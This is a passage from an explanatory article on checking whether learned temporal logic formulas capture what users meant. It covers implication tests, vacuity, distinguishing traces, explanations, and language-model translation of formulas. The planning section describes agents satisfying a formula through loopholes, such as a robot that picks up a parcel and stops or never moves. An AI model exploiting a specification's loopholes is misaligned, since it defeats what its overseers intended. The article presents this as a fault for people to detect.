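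The training in Hurley and colleagues' experiment lasted one session. Much of the research showing strong benefits from active learning, the teaching method behind the constructed runs, followed students for a semester or more. A longer course might produce better validators, but nobody appears to have tried one.

Defenders can also object that the experiments set a very demanding standard. To validate a specification, a person has to predict every behaviour it permits, and Hurley and colleagues agree that this requires an unusual amount of information. A formula can be useful even if people can't do this. Bombara and colleagues, for example, noticed from their formula for ship tracks that some normal tracks ended earlier than they had realised. Someone might also notice that a formula leaves out an important proposition, such as the temperature in a rule about air conditioning. The experiments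 didn't measure these benefits. But the demanding standard does apply when a paper recommends formulas because people can check them for safety.

Finally, both experiments used only STL specifications, in one format or another, and did not compare them with anything else. Participants might have done even worse with a reward function, a large state machine or the weights of a neural network. Hurley and colleagues cite a review of research on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly with other explanations too, even when they reported more understanding and trust. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that formulas are easy to validate, but they don't show whether formulas are easier to validate than the alternatives.

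## Checking a learned formula against what was meant

Few readers can predict every run that a formula permits, but people are much better at judging one run at a time. In the procedure below, software therefore searches the runs and people judge individual ones. Its six checks are done in order, roughly from least to most effort. The evidence for them comes from tests of single checks, mostly without human users.

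Language models are making machine-checked verification practical on a much larger scale, as the AI company Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). But a proof that a system meets its formula does not show that the formula is the right one.

### Write down the requirements first

Before seeing the formula, the user writes down a few requirements that every acceptable run must meet and a few runs that the formula must accept, because someone who reads the formula first may just restate it. In Roy and Huang's method, the teacher answers five questions that also work as prompts here: Does anything happen that shouldn't? Is anything required missing? Do events happen in the wrong order? Is a task left unfinished? Does anything happen too often or too rarely?

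A program then tests whether the learned formula φ implies each requirement h by searching for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬h. If it finds one, the user can look at it, and if none exists, every trace that φ accepts meets the requirement. The search is PSPACE-complete in general and NP-complete for traces of limited length, as Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) note in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, so it can take a long time for large formulas, though it usually doesn't for small ones. In simulated environments, each run of Roy and Huang's learner found about 300 pairs of equivalent formulas by similar searches and took about 0.2 seconds in total.

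Suppose the delivery robot's user requires a delivery (F d) and a pickup with no delivery before it (¬d U p). The formula must also accept {}{}{}{p}{d}, in which the robot starts late.

| Learned formula | Implies F d? | Implies ¬d U p? | Accepts {}{}{}{p}{d}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬d U p | no, because of {p} | yes | yes |
| F(p ∧ F d) | yes | no, because of {d}{p,d} | yes |
| G(p → F d) | no, because of {} | no, because of {} | yes |
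| p ∧ X X d | yes | yes | no |

The implication tests catch formulas that are too loose. They can't catch one that is too strict, because even "false" implies everything, so the user also needs the list of runs to accept. In this example, that list shows that p ∧ X X d is too strict. The implication tests also catch some missing propositions. If some run satisfies a formula that never mentions wet floors, that formula can't imply G ¬wet. None of these checks helps with a requirement that the user hasn't thought of.

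Roy and Huang tested a related use of requirements, in which the learner searched first among formulas that met a stated requirement on short traces. With correct requirements, the average number of labels fell from 16.0 to 14.1 on arbitrary traces, and the learner still found every target. With wrong requirements, the learner succeeded in only 58 of 100 runs, because it settled on formulas that fitted both the labels and the wrong requirement. A failed implication test can therefore mean that the requirement is wrong, so the user should judge the counterexample before rejecting the formula.

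### Look for conditions that never arise

An if-then rule holds vacuously when its "if" part is never true, as G(p → F d) does for a robot that never picks anything up.

The usual test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and evaluates the trace again. If the trace satisfies the new formula too, the replaced part didn't affect the original result. For example, replacing d with "false" in G(p → F d) gives G ¬p. The trace {}{}{} satisfies G ¬p, so the delivery requirement didn't affect the result for that trace. The trace {p}{}{d} violates G ¬p, so it satisfies the original formula only because the delivery occurs.

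Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applies this test to trained agents. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake under the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without entering a hole. One passes through the "act" square and later through "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula, but only the path through "act" shows the agent resetting when it has to. In a taxi world, every learned policy avoided the situation that would have required a return to a maintenance point. The policies satisfied the formula, but their runs provided no evidence about how they would behave in that situation.

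It makes sense to run the test for a learned formula on the recorded good traces. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave their top grade to the alarm formula G((a ∨ b) → F(G c → (d ∧ F e))). On any good run in which motion detection (c) is still off whenever a window or door opens (a ∨ b), this formula holds whether or not the part about the intruder and the alarm (d ∧ F e) is true, although that part was the point of the rule.

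Vacuity isn't always a fault, since a rule about fires should hold vacuously on most days. A wrong formula can also pass the vacuity test. For example, the reversed air-conditioning rule G(AC → Occ) isn't vacuous on any good run in which the air conditioning comes on. The definition of vacuity isn't fully settled either. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) reports earlier research showing that adding irrelevant propositions to the model can change the result of replacing subformulas in this way.

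### Look at strange runs that the formula accepts

The shortest accepted traces are a good place to start because they contain little besides what the formula requires. Roy and Huang's software can find them by formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step of a trace into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For ¬d U p, an empty step leaves the formula unchanged, a step with a pickup turns it into "true", and a step with only a delivery turns it into "false". Trying all continuations in order of length finds the shortest accepted traces first, in this case {p} and {p,d}.

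The only one-step trace that satisfies F(p ∧ F d) is {p,d}, so the user has to decide whether a pickup and a delivery at the same moment count as success.

Faults that take longer to appear are harder to find this way. With three propositions, there are 4,680 traces of one to four steps, far more than anyone will inspect.

For STL, a program can sort the accepted signals by robustness and show those with the smallest margins, which test the thresholds. TeLEx learned a speed limit of 22.01 from one drive, so a sharp turn at 22.00 passes and one at 22.02 fails. A driver can say at once whether that difference matters. But robustness measures only what the formula mentions. The boosted formula for ship tracks ignores late turns towards the island, so a ship that makes one can have as large a margin as an innocent ship, and sorting by robustness wouldn't reveal it.

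In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, constructing accepted runs did not significantly improve accuracy, which is a reason for modest expectations. Software that supplies the runs avoids the mistakes people made in constructing them, but a person still has to recognise a bad run.

### Label runs that separate rival formulas

When two candidate formulas disagree about a run, it is worth showing that run to the user, who can judge it without knowing any logic. Both ¬d U p and F(p ∧ F d) fitted the early robot sample, but {p}{}{} satisfies only ¬d U p. If the user calls that run unacceptable, we can rule out ¬d U p. If the user accepts it, perhaps because the robot may deliver the parcel tomorrow, we can rule out F(p ∧ F d).

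The remaining formula may still be wrong after this answer. F(p ∧ F d) also accepts {d}{p}{d}, in which the robot delivers before it has picked anything up. A user who rejects that run too has ruled out both formulas and needs another, such as (¬d U p) ∧ F d.

Narrowing 16 rival formulas to one takes four questions in the ideal case, where each answer halves the number left, and fifteen in the worst case, where each answer eliminates only one. Roy and Huang prove the corresponding limit for their learner, which needs at most one question fewer than the number of non-equivalent formulas, not counting the initial sample.

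In their experiments, the learner did far better than that limit. It began with ten labelled traces and then chose which others to have labelled. It needed an average of 6.2 more labels for 20 target formulas on arbitrary traces, and 2.5 more for 16 targets in simulated environments. On the largest targets, it used an average of 20.9 labels, including the first ten, and never more than 32.

The learner found every target when it compared its current formula with all the rivals. Another version compared it with only three at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. When this version tried the most similar rivals first, it failed in 36 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces. Similar rivals were often equivalent to the current formula, so no trace could separate them from it. When it instead prioritized traces that about half of the candidates accept, it succeeded in all 100 runs. In the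 environments, this change raised its successes from 40 to 64 out of 80.

These numbers come from a simulated teacher who never made a mistake. If a person had an independent 95% chance of labelling each trace correctly, all 16 labels would be right in only 44% of sessions, and one wrong label can permanently eliminate the right formula. Real sessions may also be longer. In Prasad, Greenman and colleagues' experiment, people judged a median of 8 traces to choose among three candidates, although two well-chosen questions could in principle have been enough.

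The right formula must also be among the candidates. Roy and Huang set the size limit one above the target formula's size, which a real user wouldn't know. Raising the limit from eight to nine increased the running time from about 9 to 70 seconds and memory use to 3.4 gigabytes. With an earlier tool, described in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), users give one example and a description in words, then answer questions about behaviours that distinguish the candidates. Roy and Huang object that the tool's restricted set of candidates may leave out the target.

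When there are several candidate formulas, *NeuroSTAR* (2026) builds two state machines for each. One accepts the traces that only that candidate accepts, and the other accepts the traces that it rejects but at least one other candidate accepts. The trace generator can favour traces that cover different states or transitions of these machines, so that a short list shows different kinds of disagreement.

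### Ask why a run passed or failed

Two formulas can reject the same run for different reasons, and the reasons may show that one of them is wrong. Fionda and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for a verdict. Both consist of observations, each recording that a proposition is true or false at a particular step.

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of observations that guarantees the verdict, whatever else in the trace changes.
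- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of observations whose change reverses the verdict.

A set is "minimal" if no proper subset of it would suffice. The length of the trace stays fixed. For example, both G(p → F d) and F(p ∧ F d) reject the trace {p}{}, a pickup without a delivery.

| Explanation | G(p → F d) | F(p ∧ F d) |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | There is a pickup at step 0 and no delivery at step 0 or 1. | There is no delivery at step 0 or 1. |
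| Contrastive | Remove the pickup, or add a delivery at step 0, or add one at step 1. | Add a delivery at step 0, or add one at step 1. |

The option "remove the pickup" shows the fault in G(p → F d), because the robot could have satisfied the formula by leaving the parcel where it was. Someone who saw only that the run violates both formulas would have missed this.

Every abductive explanation contains at least one observation from each contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a program can compute the two kinds together. Fionda and colleagues did this for 3,422 cases from six real event logs, using formulas that software had learned from the same logs. Given ten seconds of computing time, the program listed all the explanations in about 30% of cases. It took an average of 0.09 seconds to find the first abductive explanation and about one second to find the first contrastive one.

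The number of explanations may be a bigger obstacle than the time. In the cases that finished, the median number of abductive explanations for one run was between 12 and 177, depending on the log. The abductive explanations were short, with medians of four to six observations, but the contrastive ones had medians of 12 to 20. A reader would need help choosing among the explanations, and Fionda and colleagues didn't test them on people. Each explanation also covers only one run, so the earlier checks are needed to find a run worth explaining.

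### Plan or train with the formula

A planner given the formula as its goal will look for the easiest way to satisfy it, which is often a loophole. If the whole task is ¬d U p, the robot can pick up the parcel and stop. If the task is G(p → F d), it can stay where it is. Watching the result in simulation exposes such faults, so no one has to think of them in advance.

Good behaviour in simulation is weaker evidence. Bacchiani proves that if one formula implies another, and some policy satisfies the stricter formula with certainty, that policy is also optimal for the looser one under two common kinds of reward. A robot trained on a formula with a loophole may therefore behave as intended only because training happened to arrive at that behaviour. Training a second robot on an alternative formula may not help, since any difference between the two robots could be due to chance. Bacchiani recommends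 adding scenarios in which a rule's condition must occur. For G(p → F d), the simulation could begin with a pickup.

When an agent behaves badly, the cause also needs checking, because the fault may lie in the training rather than the formula. In one grid task, an agent had to visit several colours and avoid walls and bombs. Rewarding only complete success produced no policy that satisfied the formula in 28 attempts, even with up to two million practice episodes. With the same formula, a reward that also gave credit for getting closer to success worked in all 28.

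The user also has to find the revealing moments in hours of recordings. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that retrieves clips of a trained agent that match a query, such as "the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". Users pick conditions from menus, and the tool turns them into an LTLf formula. In one user study, laypeople could understand and write such queries. In another, people with some knowledge of AI did better at debugging agents with the tool than with a fixed video summary. Most of the other checks lack such direct evidence from people. But the participants were looking for faults in agents, not formulas, and the tool can show only what it has recorded.

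For signals, robustness can help people choose which runs to watch. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy's worst robustness on a rule with its average over the runs that break the rule. If the worst value is far lower, failures are rare but severe. After retraining based on such measures, policies in a racing game and a robot navigation task satisfied six safety rules 43.8% more often on average. However, people had written those rules in advance, and a policy can learn to follow a mistaken rule just as closely.

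### Translations by language models

Language models can help with several of these checks by translating the formula into English, turning written requirements into logic or suggesting runs to test. Translating from logic into English should be the easier direction. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* calls it relatively straightforward for first-order logic, a general-purpose logic without built-in temporal operators.

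Most recent evaluations concern the other direction, which matters for the requirements in the first check. The title of *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sums up a common finding. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 90% of the LTL formulas that language models produce are well formed, but no study reports a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* reports that its unsuccessful translations included 32 cases of missing logic and 23 in which the formula could be true even though the run violated the requirement.

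A formula can use all the right propositions and still be wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model extracted 98.5% of the propositions, but one of its formulas required the system to set an output immediately on entering a mode, which wasn't what the requirement meant.

One remedy is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a language model scores the match out of 100. The tool returned a formula that scored 95 and withheld one that scored 68, with only 40 for its time limits. A learned formula has no original sentence, so its translation has to be compared with the requirements the user wrote down at the start.

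A fluent sentence can still be ambiguous between two formulas. In one back-translation, which the judge scored at 95, if event a eventually happens, then "from now on" event b never does. This means F a → G ¬b if "now" is the start of the run, but G(a → G ¬b) if "now" is the moment when a happens. The trace {b}{a} satisfies only the second formula.

To notice such a difference, the reader can label a few short traces from the English alone and then have a program evaluate the formula on them. The traces should include one where the condition never arises, one where it arises twice, and one with the events in the wrong order. Any mismatch means either the sentence or the reader's understanding of it is wrong. This test would expose the mistranslation of Roy's coffee robot formula if the traces included a run where one door starts closed, then both doors are open and the robot collects coffee.

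A different language model can also translate the English back into logic without seeing the original formula. Software can then check whether the two formulas are equivalent, as the evaluation of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) does with reference formulas. If they differ, a trace that satisfies only one of them shows where the sentence went wrong. A person may still read the sentence differently from the model even when the formulas are equivalent. Asking a model to judge whether the sentence matches the formula is less reliable than an equivalence check, and the judge itself needs testing. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compares six such judges with an expert audit.

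None of these evaluations measures how well language models propose test runs. If a model proposes them, a program should check whether the formula accepts each run, and the user should decide whether it ought to. If the model made that decision too, it would be guessing what the user meant. Its suggestions may be most useful when the existing vocabulary can't express them. For example, if it proposes a run in which the robot delivers the wrong parcel, the user will find that p and d can't describe the mistake and that the log needs another proposition.
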